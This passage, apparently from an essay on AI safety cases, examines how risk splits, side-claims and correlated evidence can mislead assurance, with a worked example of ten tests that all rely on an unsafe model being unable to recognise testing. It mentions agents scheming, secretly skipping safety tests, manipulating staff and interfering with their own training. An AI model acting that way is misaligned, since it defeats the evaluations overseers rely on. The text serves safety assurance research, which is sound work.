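| Harm that involves human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Harm from the agent's scheming, without human malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| Harm from mistakes, without malice or scheming | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Any harm either involves human malice or doesn't, so the first division can't leave anything out. The division between scheming and mistakes is also complete if "mistakes" includes every harm that involves neither malice nor scheming. But the "mistakes" leaf then contains every danger that nobody has thought of, so whoever has to show that mistakes are rare enough must make the global judgment that the split no longer requires. That leaf resembles "all other problems" in the diagram of the car that wouldn't start, a category that even professional mechanics underestimated.

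Harms with several causes are also hard to assign to a branch. The draft has a side-claim that each scenario belongs to exactly one branch, and it puts mixed cases in the branch for the dominant cause. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that they haven't yet tested this rule on such cases. For example, an employee might ask the agent to skip a safety test, and the agent might secretly skip several more. The team responsible for malice and the team responsible for scheming could each assume that the other had handled the case.

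The draft also has a side-claim that the company has identified all residual risks. One objection is that working with the agent for a long time may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues rate this objection as serious and don't think more evidence or better arguments could answer it.

Some of the problems they found don't belong to any single step. The draft relies on DeepMind's argument in one place and describes it as flawed in another. When they compared their case with government guidance on disloyal employees, they noticed they hadn't considered whether the agent might manipulate staff or give an outsider access to the company's systems. A checker who approved each step separately would probably have missed both problems.

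Side-claims therefore still require a global judgment, but they make it visible, so people know what to challenge. They can also let experts make that judgment in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing a general theory of what makes software testing sound, having others review it, and reusing it in many safety cases. Each new case would then only have to show that the theory applies. For now, such theories are scarce, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to split a case so that it covers everything relevant.

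Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would also require the person who approves a system to say which parts of the case they understand themselves, and why they are justified in relying on others for the rest. The researchers devised tests of this understanding but haven't tried them on real decision-makers. In a large company, the chief executive might rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. It is unclear how the chief executive could tell whether this chain deserves trust.

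### Ten tests that share an assumption

A step in Lean is either valid or not, but the evidence in a safety case is usually uncertain, and small doubts add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case in which every component had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component.

Adding up doubts is at least cautious, because the chance that something on a list goes wrong is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, however the failures are related. RobotCorp can therefore add its allowances without assuming that the failures are independent. Evidence for a claim is harder to combine, because several findings that point the same way are much more convincing when they are independent.

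Suppose developers think that a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and then run ten tests. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is nevertheless unsafe is

0.3¹⁰ / (0.9¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 0.000017

or about 0.0017%.

But all ten tests may rest on one assumption, for example that an unsafe model can't tell when someone is testing it. Suppose this assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, an unsafe model passes each test as often as a safe one. An unsafe model then has a 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ chance of passing all ten, or about 3.5%. A safe model still passes all ten about 35% of the time, so the chance that this model is unsafe is about 9.1%, more than 5,000 times the earlier figure.

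| Tests passed | Chance the model is unsafe if the tests are independent | Chance if a shared assumption may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.41% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.00000003% | 9.1% |

After about five tests, running more of the same kind achieves almost nothing. Research on the shared assumption would help much more. If it reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the chance that the model is unsafe would fall to about 1%.

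Better answers to the leaves wouldn't fix this. Suppose a different reviewer assesses each test and, after allowing for the doubtful assumption, correctly concludes that an unsafe model passes it 36% of the time. Anyone who combines the ten answers as if they were independent will still put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.01%, when it is really 9.1%.

To notice the problem, the person who checks this step would have to judge whether the ten tests might all fail for the same reason, which may not appear in any of the separate reports. The assumption can be added as an eleventh leaf, and the rule for combining the answers can take account of it, but only after somebody suspects it.

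*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this problem will be severe when AI agents do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. The agents may make the same mistakes because they share training data and methods, and the people who review their work may share biases too. The links between papers can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

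Comparing the papers two at a time isn't always enough, because a group of papers can be related even when no two are. Suppose three papers each have a 50% chance of being misleading, and that either exactly one of them misleads or all three do. Any two both mislead a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. But all three also mislead a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as independent papers would.

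*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that current methods of scalable oversight don't handle this well because they assume that combining the sub-answers is straightforward. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses the problem by requiring the estimator to specify how the subclaims depend on one another, but it reliably rewards honest answers only if the split is stable.

### Choosing the papers that matter

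A smaller body of evidence is easier to combine. An AI agent could select the few most important papers out of hundreds, and people could study those papers and how they relate. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that people would then have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers are important. By selecting the papers, the agent is splitting the task. If it picks three papers out of fifty, a person can check all three thoroughly and still not know that one of the other 47 showed that the model recognises when it is being tested.

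The paper also suggests that an agent could write a few new reports summarising the findings of the whole body of research. Developers would score these reports by how well a second agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from them. This would discourage the first agent from leaving out awkward results, because the second agent would then predict some conclusions wrongly. However, the proposal is untested, and if all the original papers wrongly assume that the model can't recognise tests, reports that repeat the error could still get a perfect score.

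Engineers can record how pieces of evidence are related in a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram with arrows between uncertain claims that affect one another. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* mentions this as a technique that may help. If ten arrows lead from "The model can't recognise tests" to the ten test results, the calculation will give 9.1% instead of 0.0017%, and an expert can check each arrow separately. But if nobody thinks to include that claim, the result will be calculated as if the tests were independent, even if every arrow in the diagram is correct.
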